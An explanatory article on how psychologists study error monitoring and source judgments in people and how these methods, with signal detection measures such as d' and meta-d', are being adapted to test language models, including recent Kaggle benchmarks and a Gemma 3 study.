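# Error monitoring and source judgments in language models: noticing one's own mistakes and telling where information came from

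## What are error monitoring and source judgments, and how do they work in people?

Error monitoring is the ability to notice one's own mistakes. A source judgment is a judgment about whether one read a piece of information, heard it from someone else, or came up with it oneself. Both are part of metacognition, the ability to know, monitor and control one's own mental processes. Psychologists have studied error monitoring experimentally since the 1960s and have had a detailed theory of source judgments since the early 1980s. Since 2025, researchers have been adapting these methods to language models.

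An invented conversation shows both abilities failing. A user asks a chat model what year the Suez Canal opened. The model answers 1859, the year digging began, but the canal opened in 1869. When the user asks for a short timeline, the model repeats 1859 without correcting it. Later the user asks where that date came from, and the model replies that the user mentioned it at the start, though the user had mentioned no date. The wrong year is a factual error, repeating it without correction is a failure of error monitoring, and attributing it to the user is a false source judgment. The last two failures can occur separately, since a model could catch the wrong year and still say that it came from the user.

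### Monitoring and control

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines both abilities in a taxonomy developed at Google DeepMind for comparing AI systems with people. The taxonomy divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including metacognition, which it divides further into knowledge, monitoring and control. Error monitoring and source judgments both come under monitoring. Confidence calibration, the ability to estimate accurately how likely an answer is to be right, is a separate entry under monitoring. Error correction, the ability to change what one is doing to repair a mistake, comes under control.

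A student who puts 70 per cent confidence on every exam answer and gets 70 per cent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot identify any of her mistakes. People can also correct an answer without noticing an error, as when someone withdraws it only because the examiner raised an eyebrow. Someone else may notice that a long sum has gone wrong but be unable to correct it because they can't find the mistake.

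Burnell and colleagues define each ability by what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. They also warn that some parts of human cognition may prove irrelevant to artificial systems. Still, they take both abilities directly from research on people, and they list metacognition as an area where existing AI tests have large gaps.

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) distinguish monitoring from control in human memory by dividing it into two levels. The object level does the work, such as learning a list of words or recalling one of them, and the meta level holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. Acting on a process does not by itself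 yield information about that process, so monitoring has to be logically independent of control.

Nelson and Narens treat introspection as behaviour that needs explaining. They examine people's reports on their own minds as a student of optics examines a telescope, to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts, rather than assuming that it gives a valid view. A 1988 experiment shows why this is needed. The experimenters told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a coming test, and the students then recalled 49 per cent. Their monitoring was badly off, yet they used it to decide when to stop studying. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that answers that come to mind easily are often right, but that in hurried reasoning the same ease produces an illusion of correctness. Nelson and Narens's approach also suits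 language models, since a model's statement about its own answer is more output, and experiments are needed to find out whether it tracks anything.

### How people notice their own errors

Much of what psychologists know about error monitoring starts from the work of Patrick Rabbitt, who in the 1960s had people make simple choices quickly, so that they occasionally gave the wrong response. According to Yeung and Summerfield's review, *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012), Rabbitt's subjects detected and corrected their own errors very reliably without being told about them. They did worse when the stimulus appeared only briefly, and worse again when the next stimulus came soon after their response. Both findings suggest that noticing an error depends on processing that continues after the response. Rabbitt compared it to a committee that acts on the first votes and then discovers,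 as later votes arrive, that the majority disagrees.

Later theories mostly put this idea into the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option over another adds up noisily until the total reaches a bound and triggers a response. A hasty error happens when noise carries the total to the wrong bound. Evidence continues to arrive, and if it moves the total back far enough, the person changes her mind. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which Resulaj and colleagues observed such changes of mind. Subjects judged which way a cloud of dots was moving by pushing a handle towards one of two targets about 20 centimetres away, and on some trials they set off towards one target and then swerved to the other. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so the swerve had to draw on evidence that had already entered the eye but had not yet counted towards the choice. Subjects swerved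 from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

Based on the evidence, Yeung and Summerfield think that noticing an error and correcting it are separate events. Corrections can follow the error within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and people make them even when told not to. Explicitly reporting an error is slower and more deliberate, suffers more from distraction, and declines more with age. People sometimes correct an error without realizing they made one.

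Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp support the same conclusion. These studies usually produce errors with the flanker task, in which people must respond quickly to the middle letter of three, such as the H in SHS, while the outer letters prompt the wrong response. With mild time pressure, people can get more than 20 per cent of these mismatched trials wrong. Within 100 milliseconds of an error, a negative deflection called the error-related negativity, or ERN, appears over the front and middle of the scalp. A positive wave called the error positivity, or Pe, peaks further back 200 to 400 milliseconds later. In another task, people had to look away from a target but sometimes looked at it by mistake. They corrected all of these errors but noticed only half. The ERN was the same size whether or not they noticed the error, while the Pe appeared robustly only for errors they noticed.

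Yeung and Summerfield conclude that the ERN accompanies quick, automatic correction and the Pe accompanies explicit noticing, though they add that researchers still dispute what each wave does. The distinction between correction and noticing matters more here than that dispute. If the two can occur separately even in people, then a system that corrects its answer hasn't shown that it noticed a mistake.

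Another experiment in the review suggests that noticing an error is a matter of degree. Subjects made difficult brightness judgments under time pressure and then reported whether each answer was right or wrong, while the experimenters varied the payments to make them more or less willing to report an error. The reports fit a graded scale from sure of being right to sure of being wrong, on which each subject sets a cut-off for reporting an error that shifts with the payments. The size of the Pe followed that scale. Whether someone reports an error therefore depends on both how well they can detect it and how willing they are to report it.

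Researchers who study confidence mostly use judgments that stay hard however long people look, and people making them are often unsure but rarely certain that they have erred. Researchers who study error monitoring mostly use easy tasks under time pressure, where people usually know at once that they have made a mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 is like the first group, because she has no better knowledge to check her answer against, whereas someone who knows the date but misspeaks is like the second. Yeung and Summerfield also point out that nearly all of this work concerns single, discrete choices. In extended actions, such as steering a bicycle along a winding lane, no moment separates deciding from evaluating, and they doubt that the theories will carry over to such actions without new models.

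### Why noticing takes a second signal

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) explains mathematically why people need information beyond the choice itself to know that the choice was wrong. Suppose a person has to judge whether some dots are moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). Her senses give her a noisy reading X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ². She answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence is the probability that her answer matches d, given the information she has when she rates her confidence.

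In a first-order account the same reading X serves for both the answer and the confidence. If left and right are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(d = 1 | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²)).

When X is positive she answers "right", and this probability is above one half. When X is negative it is below one half, but then she answers "left", and her confidence in "left" is one minus that number, which is again above one half. Either way her confidence in the answer she gave comes to

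1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²)),

which never falls below 0.5. Take a trial on which the dots move left and noise produces a reading of +0.05. She answers "right", which is wrong, and with σ = 1 her confidence is about 0.52. With an unluckier reading of +1 she would be just as wrong and 88 per cent confident. She can feel unsure, but she can never think that she is probably mistaken, because a reading that favoured the other answer would have made her give the other answer.

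Fleming and Daw take detecting an error to mean thinking that some other answer is more likely to be right than the one given. When there are many possible answers instead of two, a person's confidence in their answer can fall well under 0.5 even though they still think it more likely to be right than any other, so confidence under 0.5 doesn't by itself mean they have detected an error.

One explanation for how people notice their mistakes is that they get more evidence after answering. In what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model, which expresses Rabbitt's committee mathematically, this second reading is added to the first. If the second reading in the example is −1, the total is −0.95, the probability of "right" drops to about 0.13, and she now believes she made a mistake.

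Their own proposal, the second-order model, does not need later evidence. They ask the reader to imagine two people, an actor who answers and a rater who judges how likely the actor's answers are to be right. Each gets a separate noisy reading of the same dots, X_act for the actor and X_conf for the rater. The two readings have some correlation ρ, because they come from the same dots, and one may be noisier than the other. The rater sees what the actor answered, call it a, but has no access to the actor's reading. She therefore works out

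P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) · P(a | X_conf, d).

The first factor is what the rater's own reading indicates about the dots. The second is the chance that the actor would have given answer a if the dots were moving in direction d. Fleming and Daw propose that a single person judges her own answers in the same way, with actor and rater as two partly separate streams of information in one brain. In one of their simulations, when the rater's reading favors neither direction, her confidence in the actor is still around 0.7 because she knows that the actor is usually right.

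In simulations where the actor gets about 84 per cent of trials right, the rater catches the most errors when her own reading is precise. When the two readings are equally noisy and the correlation between them approaches 1, they become the same reading, the model reduces to the first-order case, and she catches none. A higher correlation makes her catch fewer errors even if her reading stays equally precise, because she shares more of the actor's mistakes. A precise and fairly independent rater can know more than the actor did, so a person can judge her own answers better than the answers themselves would suggest. By contrast, people with blindsight, who cannot see consciously because of damage to the visual cortex, can do well above chance on visual discriminations but have a poor idea of which trials they got right.

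The postdecisional model is formally a special case of the second-order model, so the term "second-order" can cover both. A second-order signal is an evaluation of an answer that is partly independent of the process that produced the answer, so the evaluation can conflict with the answer.

How closely people follow the full second-order model is less settled. Studies commonly find that stronger evidence raises confidence in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones, but all three models reproduce this, so it can't distinguish between them. A prediction about when people rate their confidence could. In the second-order model, a person's answer is a clue to the evidence behind their decision, so people should tell their right answers from their wrong ones better, and be somewhat less confident overall, if they rate their confidence after answering rather than before. Fleming and Daw cite an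 anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people who answered first did tell right from wrong better. Their confidence was also lower, but not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments with the same gain in self-evaluation, and a drop in confidence in one of them. In contrast, *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* (Filevich, Koß and Faivre, 2020) found that signals related to responding raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The role of people's own actions is therefore unsettled, but this doesn't affect the argument about the first-order floor, which follows from arithmetic.

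### How people tell where a memory came from

Most researchers work from the theory of source judgments that Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. Source monitoring is their name for the processes by which people make these judgments. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, that a memory typically carries no tag or label that specifies what it is, so people infer its source from whatever features come to mind.

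Those features include sights and sounds, the place and time, the meaning of the material, the feelings that went with it, and traces of mental work such as reasoning or deliberately forming an image. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio rather than saw it on television. Memories of things that came from outside tend to be rich in perceptual detail and poor in traces of mental work, and *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* describes memories of one's own thoughts, plans and dreams as showing the opposite pattern. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so the same inference that usually identifies the source correctly will sometimes get it wrong. Johnson and Mitchell stress that accurate and inaccurate source judgments come from the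 same mechanism.

People usually infer where a memory came from quickly and without reflection, but they switch to slower checking when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a person might vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week and reject the memory.

People also use plausibility to judge where information came from. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, they may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses tend to be right when the source matches expectations, even if the person doesn't remember reading the statement. Tests of source judgments therefore have to account for correct guesses.

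Researchers distinguish three kinds of source monitoring. External source monitoring means telling apart two outside sources, such as two speakers. Internal source monitoring means telling apart two things one did oneself, such as saying a word and only thinking it. Reality monitoring means telling what one produced oneself from what came from outside. There are many other kinds of laboratory task. For example, HED, a shared vocabulary for annotating experiments, has entries for tasks in which people must recall whether they saw or heard an item, or which of two exercises they did on it, such as rating how pleasant or how concrete it was. In the invented conversation, the user's question about where 1859 came from calls for reality monitoring, because the model has to tell whether it came from the user or from the model itself.

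Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring in 1981, a year after they published an experiment similar in form to a chat. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) had two students hold a "conversation" by taking turns saying single words while other students listened. Later, everyone had to identify who had said each word, and the speakers did better than the listeners. Both groups had heard the same words, but each speaker had also produced half of them, and that experience seems to have left something in memory that helped them tell who had said what.

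The theory also predicts that people will confuse the two sources more when the memories are more alike, and they do. Subjects who listened to some words and imagined others later had more trouble telling which words they had heard if they had imagined the others in the speaker's voice than in their own.

People in these tasks not only lack information but are also biased towards attributing words to someone else. *If I had said it I would have remembered it* describes an experiment by Foley, Johnson and Raye in which people heard some words and said others aloud. On the later test they sometimes mistook a new word for an old one, and when they did, they tended to judge that they had heard it rather than said it. Foley and colleagues' explanation is that people expect to remember what they themselves said, so they infer that a word that seems only faintly familiar came from somebody else.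 The false reply about the Suez Canal errs in the same direction, towards the other party, but this similarity is not evidence of a common cause.

Source judgments fail in several characteristic ways. Misinformation errors matter most in practice because they can affect what eyewitnesses report. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed in 1978 that people who pick up a detail from questions about an event may later remember it as part of the event. People can also supply the false detail themselves. Johnson and Mitchell recount that people who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may misremember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it at the time, and that people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. In these cases, people mistake their own inferences for something they heard. In unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia,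 the reverse happens, and someone else's idea comes back to mind and feels like one's own. Source amnesia is remembering a piece of information but not where it came from. It is extremely common and mostly harmless, since a person can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without any idea who told her. It leads to an error when she guesses the source and mistakes the guess for a memory.

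According to Johnson and Mitchell, all such errors are more likely when people are distracted during the event, the sources are very similar, people have too little time to judge, or they apply a lax standard of evidence. The hippocampus binds the features of an event together, which makes later inference from them possible, and frontal regions help evaluate those features. Damage to frontal regions can produce confabulation, in which a patient sincerely recounts things that never happened. Children and older adults find source monitoring harder than young adults do, and the difficulty grows as the sources become more alike.

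### What a chat model has in place of human memory

A chat model stores several kinds of information, which differ a good deal in what they could contribute to noticing an error or naming a source.

A language model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that make up the model. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the model predicts its training text better, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. Whatever the model has learned from training, called its parametric knowledge, is stored in the weights, with no separate compartment for a topic such as the Suez Canal. Each training step changes a great many weights at once, and nothing in the procedure records which document a fact came from. The weights are therefore like a human memory without a source label, except that a person may be able to infer the source from a remembered voice or room, while a model may have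 no such details to use. The model may still name a plausible source for a fact, as the newspaper reader does.

The context window is the text that a model can read while it answers. It holds the instructions, any documents, the user's turns and the model's own earlier turns. In a chat, special markers show where each turn begins and whose it is. A person has to infer whether she said something or heard it, but in the invented conversation the year 1859 appears in a turn labeled as the model's, so in principle the model could have settled the user's question by checking that turn. However, the label shows only whose turn the words are in, and whoever controls the software can insert text that the model never wrote, called a prefill, into the model's turn.

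A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the model's weights to change the list, drawing in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They last only for the current computation, but researchers with access to a model's internals can record them and look for information that does not appear in the model's output.

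Repeating that work on the whole conversation for every new token would be wasteful, so the software stores part of the result in a cache. For each token already processed, the cache holds a key and a value at each layer. The key governs how strongly later tokens will draw on that token, and the value is what they draw. A model commenting on its earlier answer can therefore use both the words and stored results of the processing that took place as it wrote them. The same weights applied to the same text give the same keys and values, apart from rounding, whoever wrote the text, so these results are not a memory of having written the answer. Any difference between the model's own words and inserted ones has to lie in how well the words fit with what the model had computed just before them.

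One measure of that fit is the log-probability. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software picks one. The token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability, which is about −0.7 for a probability of one half and about −4.6 for one in a hundred. The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probability comes from the same computation that produced the answer, so it is the nearest thing a model has to Fleming and Daw's first-order signal. If the software always picks the most probable token, each token in the answer had the highest log-probability of any at its step.

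Chat software commonly picks among possible outputs with some randomness instead of always taking the most probable one, so a model can write 1859 after giving 1869 a higher probability. That would be something like a slip of the finger, and the model could catch it using the probabilities it had already computed. But if the model gave 1859 the highest probability, checking the probabilities would only confirm that answer. To notice the error, the model would need to do some further computation on the finished answer that does not simply repeat the computation that produced it.

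## How can the two abilities be tested and scored in a language model?

A researcher can test whether a model does any such further computation by having it answer a set of questions, asking it after each answer whether that answer was correct, and comparing its replies with an answer key. The conclusions she can draw depend on how she sets up the test and scores the replies.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

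Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 750 of them right and 250 wrong. When a researcher asks about each one, the model says that 735 of the right answers and 170 of the wrong ones are correct. It has judged 815 answers accurately (735 right and 80 wrong), or 81.5 per cent. A model that called every answer correct would reach 75 per cent. This model also missed 170 of its 250 errors, or 68 per cent.

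The simplest fix is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers the model accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Here that is (98 + 32)/2, or 65 per cent. A model that always answered "correct" would score 50 per cent, however many of the answers were right. But balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a model scores 65 per cent because it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones poorly, or because it distinguishes them fairly well but leans towards answering "correct".

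### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory. Imagine that each answer gives the judge some amount of internal evidence that it is right. The evidence varies from answer to answer along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for wrong answers and on some higher value, d', for right ones. The judge says "correct" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off k. It then accepts right answers at a rate H and wrong answers at a rate F, where

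H = Φ(d' − k) and F = Φ(−k),

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d' − k and z(F) = −k, and subtracting the second from the first removes the cut-off:

d' = z(H) − z(F).

This is the sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. The response bias c is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between them, k − d'/2, which comes to

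c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

For the invented model, H is 0.98 and F is 0.68. Its sensitivity (d') is 2.054 − 0.468, or about 1.59, and its bias (c) is about −1.26. A d' of 0 would mean guessing, and a negative c means a lean towards "correct". The model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones quite well, but it still judges most of the wrong ones correct because its cut-off is very lax.

A judge with the same d' and no bias would accept 79 per cent of the right answers and reject 79 per cent of the wrong ones. It would catch about 197 errors instead of 80, but its raw accuracy would fall to 78.6 per cent, because a lenient judge scores higher on raw accuracy when most answers are right. The unbiased judge would also wrongly reject about 160 right answers, so whether it is more useful depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms.

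In the human experiments, payments changed how willing people were to report an error. The wording of a prompt might have the same effect on a model, so if a new prompt makes a model report more errors, one has to check whether d' rose or only c changed.

The same formulas work for source judgments. Suppose a user and a model take turns contributing single words, 100 each, much as the two students did in Raye and Johnson's experiment, and the model must later say who contributed each word. It attributes 76 of the user's words and 62 of its own to the user. Then d' is z(0.76) − z(0.62), or about 0.40, and c is about −0.51. The model can barely tell the two sources apart, and its strong bias towards answering "the user" makes its memory for the user's words look better than it is.

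That small d' is uncertain because it is based on only 200 words. If the judgments are independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.77, which barely excludes zero, the value expected from guessing. The interval for the error example, with 1,000 answers, runs from about 1.3 to 1.85.

Sensitivity (d') can't be computed directly if a model accepts every right answer, because H is then 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly first. d' is also supposed to stay the same when the cut-off changes, but it doesn't if the two bell curves have different widths. Finally, d' doesn't show what information the judge used. If all the user's words were foods and all the model's were cities, the model could separate them by topic, so the experimenter should assign words to the two sources at random.

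### Scoring graded confidence

A yes-or-no judgment may convey less information than the model has. Researchers therefore often ask for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, or use a number that the model doesn't state, such as the log-probability of its answer. They usually score such ratings with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have ratings of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones have ratings of 80 and 50. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher rating in four, the lower rating in one, and the same rating in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

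AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so being lax does not lower a judge's score. If the invented model reported its evidence as a graded rating, and the evidence followed the two bell curves exactly, its AUROC would be Φ(d'/√2), or about 0.87.

Psychologists who study memory have long used the gamma correlation between confidence and correctness, which uses the same pairs but ignores ties. Gamma is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating minus the number in which it has the lower one, divided by the sum of the two. For the five answers above, this gives (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. Ignoring ties can make a judge look much better than it is. The invented model's yes-or-no replies have a gamma of 0.92, because a pair counts only when the model accepted one answer and rejected the other, and in those pairs it nearly always accepted the right one. Most pairs that involve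 one of the 170 missed errors are ties, so they are left out.

Adding ten points to every rating would change neither the AUROC nor gamma, so neither of them measures calibration.

Both also depend on how hard the original task was. In Fleming and Daw's first-order account of judging moving dots, a person with noise of σ = 1 gets 84 per cent of trials right, and her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.80. With σ = 2, she gets 69 per cent right and the AUROC falls to about 0.66, although she evaluates her answers in the same way.

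Meta-d' adjusts for this. It is the d' that an ideal first-order judge would need in the task to produce the real judge's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the d' that the real judge achieved in the task gives a ratio, which is 1 in both versions of the dot example. A ratio below 1 means that the confidence rating did not use some of the information behind the choice. A ratio above 1 means that the rating used information that the choice did not, which would be evidence of a second-order signal. That makes meta-d' the most informative of these measures here, but it needs many trials. It also needs a task with two alternatives, such as judging statements true or false, because an open question, such as what year a canal opened, provides no task d' to divide by.

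The table shows the measures applied to the two invented examples. The AUROC values assume graded ratings and bell curves of equal width, and neither example includes what meta-d' requires.

| Measure | Question it answers | Error example | Source example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How often is the judgment right? | 81.5% | 57% |
| Balanced accuracy | How often would it be right if both kinds of item were equally common? | 65% | 57% |
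| d' | How well does the judge separate the two kinds, apart from any habit of reply? | 1.59 | 0.40 |
| c | Which reply does the judge favour, and how strongly? | −1.26 | −0.51 |
| AUROC | How often does a rating put a random pair in the right order? | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Gamma | How much do right orderings outnumber wrong ones, leaving out ties? | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Meta-d' | How much of the information behind the answer reaches the confidence? | – | – |

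### What the test asks the model to do

Two tests can produce the same d' but measure quite different things, depending largely on whether the errors are the model's own or planted by the experimenter. An experimenter who plants errors knows where each one is and can give every model the same set, but the model often would not have made those errors itself. For example, if a text says the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and the model would correctly answer 1869, the wrong date will have a low log-probability, and the model may flag it only because it is unexpected. If the model wrote 1859 itself because that was its most probable answer, there would be no low log-probability to signal the error. A good score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect its own.

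Using the model's own errors avoids that problem but makes models harder to compare, because each model makes different errors. A strong model may get all the easy questions right and make only mistakes that are hard for anyone to notice. It could then look worse at monitoring errors than a weak model that makes many obvious ones.

The experimenter can also choose whose turn a text appears in. She can paste the model's own answer into a user's message, or prefill another writer's answer in the model's turn. If she compares only the model's answers in its own turn with other people's answers in the user's turn, either authorship or the turn label could explain a difference. To separate them, she needs all four combinations of author and turn. Tests of source judgments need the same control, because a model that reads the turn labels can report sources perfectly without any other trace of what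 it wrote.

A model asked whether an answer is correct may solve the problem again and compare the results. Suppose its second answer matches its first on 75 per cent of the questions it first got right, but on only 40 per cent of those it got wrong, because wrong answers vary more. If the model calls the first answer correct whenever the two match, its d' is z(0.75) − z(0.40), or about 0.93, even though it never evaluates the first answer itself. This may be a sensible way to catch errors in practice, but it lets problem-solving ability raise the score on a test of monitoring. Researchers can limit this confound by requiring a one-word verdict before any working, though a model may still redo part of the problem inside its layers.

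Asking a model about its answer can change the result. A question like "Are you sure?" hints that something is wrong, and the model may respond by withdrawing right and wrong answers alike. That changes c but not d', and a researcher who counts only the withdrawn errors would mistake it for better monitoring. Researchers can instead let the model continue its task and watch whether it stops or corrects itself unprompted. This is closer to ordinary use, but silence is hard to interpret because the model may have registered the error and continued anyway. Researchers also have to decide which remarks count as a reaction.

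Experimenters can also infer confidence from a model's choices. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon objects that even a well-calibrated stated confidence may not influence what the model does next, and suggests betting games in which the model can answer or abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 0.75. By varying the penalty, the experimenter can narrow down the model's implied confidence.

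As zxsimon acknowledges, this assumes a rational, risk-neutral player. There is some reason to doubt that models are risk-neutral. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, a talk on Google's data-science competition platform Kaggle, Kaggle staff members Kang and Aaron (2026) describe poker matches between models. They report that Grok often bets everything while other models play conservatively, and that some newer models do worse because they avoid risk. A risk-averse model would abstain often, and a researcher using the formula would mistake its caution for low confidence.

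### Whether self-judgment adds anything

An important control is to have a second model judge the same questions and answers. Suppose both models detect the first model's errors with a d' of 1.6. The second model had only the text and its own ability to check answers. The first may have used nothing more, so its score is no evidence that it has special information about its own work.

The control works best when each model judges both sets of answers. Suppose model A scores 1.6 on its own answers and 1.9 on model B's, while B scores 1.3 on A's answers and 1.6 on its own. A leads by 0.3 on both sets, so it is the better judge, but its lead on its own answers could be mistaken for self-knowledge if only those answers were tested. If a model had special access to its own work, it would score higher on its own answers than its general skill as a judge and the ease of spotting those errors would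 predict.

A model that shows no extra gain from judging its own answers could still have some useful inside information. It presumably shares more blind spots with the writer than a different model does, and these could cancel the benefit. Fleming and Daw's rater likewise catches fewer errors the more closely her reading correlates with the actor's. Comparing several outside judges, some closely related to the first model and some not, would help to separate the two effects.

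Burnell and colleagues define error monitoring by what a system can do, so by their definition a model that reliably catches its own errors has the ability, even if every other model could catch them too. That may be enough for someone deploying the model. The control is needed to support the further claim that the model monitors its own processing rather than checking a text that happens to be its own.

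### DeepMind's evaluation protocol

The DeepMind taxonomy gives error monitoring and source judgments a one-line definition each and no specific test, but it includes a general protocol for testing all its abilities. Burnell and colleagues propose to run a system on a broad set of tasks, give the same tasks to people, and report where the system falls in the distribution of human scores. Each task should target a particular ability, and the tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because quirks of format can raise or lower the scores of both people and machines. The items should come from a private, held-out set, so that they can't have been in the system's training data, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

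The proposed human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. A system's score on a faculty such as metacognition is then the percentage of those people it outperforms. This comparison is harder to make for error monitoring than for arithmetic, because people and models who answer the same questions will make different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to notice than others. Giving everyone the same planted errors would fix that, but the test would no longer measure whether they notice their own.

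Error monitoring is also difficult to test in isolation, since a model can pass by solving the problem again. Burnell and colleagues list poor isolation of the target ability as one of the main sources of uncertainty in any such score, along with badly chosen prompts or tasks and randomness in model outputs. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, but they concede that this can spoil a test. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system has a search engine. A search engine would also spoil a test of error monitoring if the model could look up the canal's opening date before judging its answer.

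Less visible parts of the set-up also affect scores. Kang and Aaron describe a benchmark that Kaggle published with one AI lab. A competing lab then reran it and got much better results for its own model. The rerun used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to save space. Kaggle had not switched it on for any model. Compaction would especially affect a test of source judgments, because it can remove the turns the model needs to consult.

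Burnell and colleagues see a gap in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, but find many useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge. This is their overall assessment, and they don't count the tests for each ability. They add that many of the good benchmarks are fully public, so a model may score high because it saw the items in training.

### The Kaggle contest

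DeepMind and Kaggle tried to fill the gaps with a public contest for new benchmarks. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, it was open from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and had five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Kang and Aaron note that judging originality in such contests still requires human experts, and that getting the experts to agree takes additional work.

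One of the four overall prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark about metacognition. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release by the winners' employer, Eros Innovation, reports that the researchers ran GAUGE on eight models from four families, with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The benchmark tests calibration (how accurately a model assesses its own confidence), control (whether it behaves differently when it is unsure, for instance by abstaining), and whether the two are connected. The release doesn't describe any task in which a model has to find a mistake it has already made, or any task about sources.

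zxsimon and a partner entered two benchmarks, one on metacognition and one on executive functions, and won a track prize for the second, a set of simple strategy games called Turn Bench. Neither this account nor Eros Innovation's release names the two winners of the metacognition track, so both leave open whether a test of errors or sources won there.

Turn Bench produced a good example of a model noticing a mistake without correcting it, although it was not built to look for one. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake" and that it should have gathered gold instead, then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building. A score based on wins and losses would record only the failure. This is a single transcript, and it doesn't show how often the model fails to notice such mistakes.

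*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) presents another set of tests hosted on Kaggle. Its five diagnostics measure how well a model's confidence matches its correctness. Oliveira says they are calibration probes, not a validated scale of metacognition.

Of these benchmarks, *Prajna-Bench* (2026) deals most directly with a model's own errors. It is a self-published entry in the metacognition track and claims no prize. It gave seven models 100 items in each of three runs, then had them reflect on their answers and measured the share of initial errors they corrected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected the most, at 42 per cent, followed by DeepSeek R1 at 40 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the fewest, at 12 per cent, and the other four models ranged from 23 per cent (Gemma-3-27B) to 33 per cent (GPT-5.4). Gemini 2.5 Pro also reported complete confidence on 27 per cent of the items but was right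 on only 57.9 per cent of those.

These percentages measure error correction, so a model that noticed a mistake but couldn't repair it would count as failing, and a model that changed its answer for no good reason could count as succeeding if the new answer happened to be right. The published results also don't include how often reflection turned a right answer into a wrong one. Without that rate one can't compute d', so the 42 per cent could come from good monitoring or from a general readiness to change answers.

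## Can a model tell that an answer it has just given is wrong?

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured both rates needed to compute d' for a model judging its own answers. They gave 7,227 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset to Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model released by Google in 2025. The model had to answer each question briefly, without reasoning, and then pick one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate prompt, it saw the question and its answer again and had to reply Y if the answer was correct or N if it wasn't. Finally, it saw the question, the answer and its verdict, and gave a second answer.

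Gemma got 75.5 per cent of the questions right at the first attempt. It endorsed 98 per cent of its right answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. The invented model that gave 1,000 answers had the same rates, so Gemma too combined fairly good sensitivity (published d' of 1.67) with a very lax cut-off (published c of −1.34).

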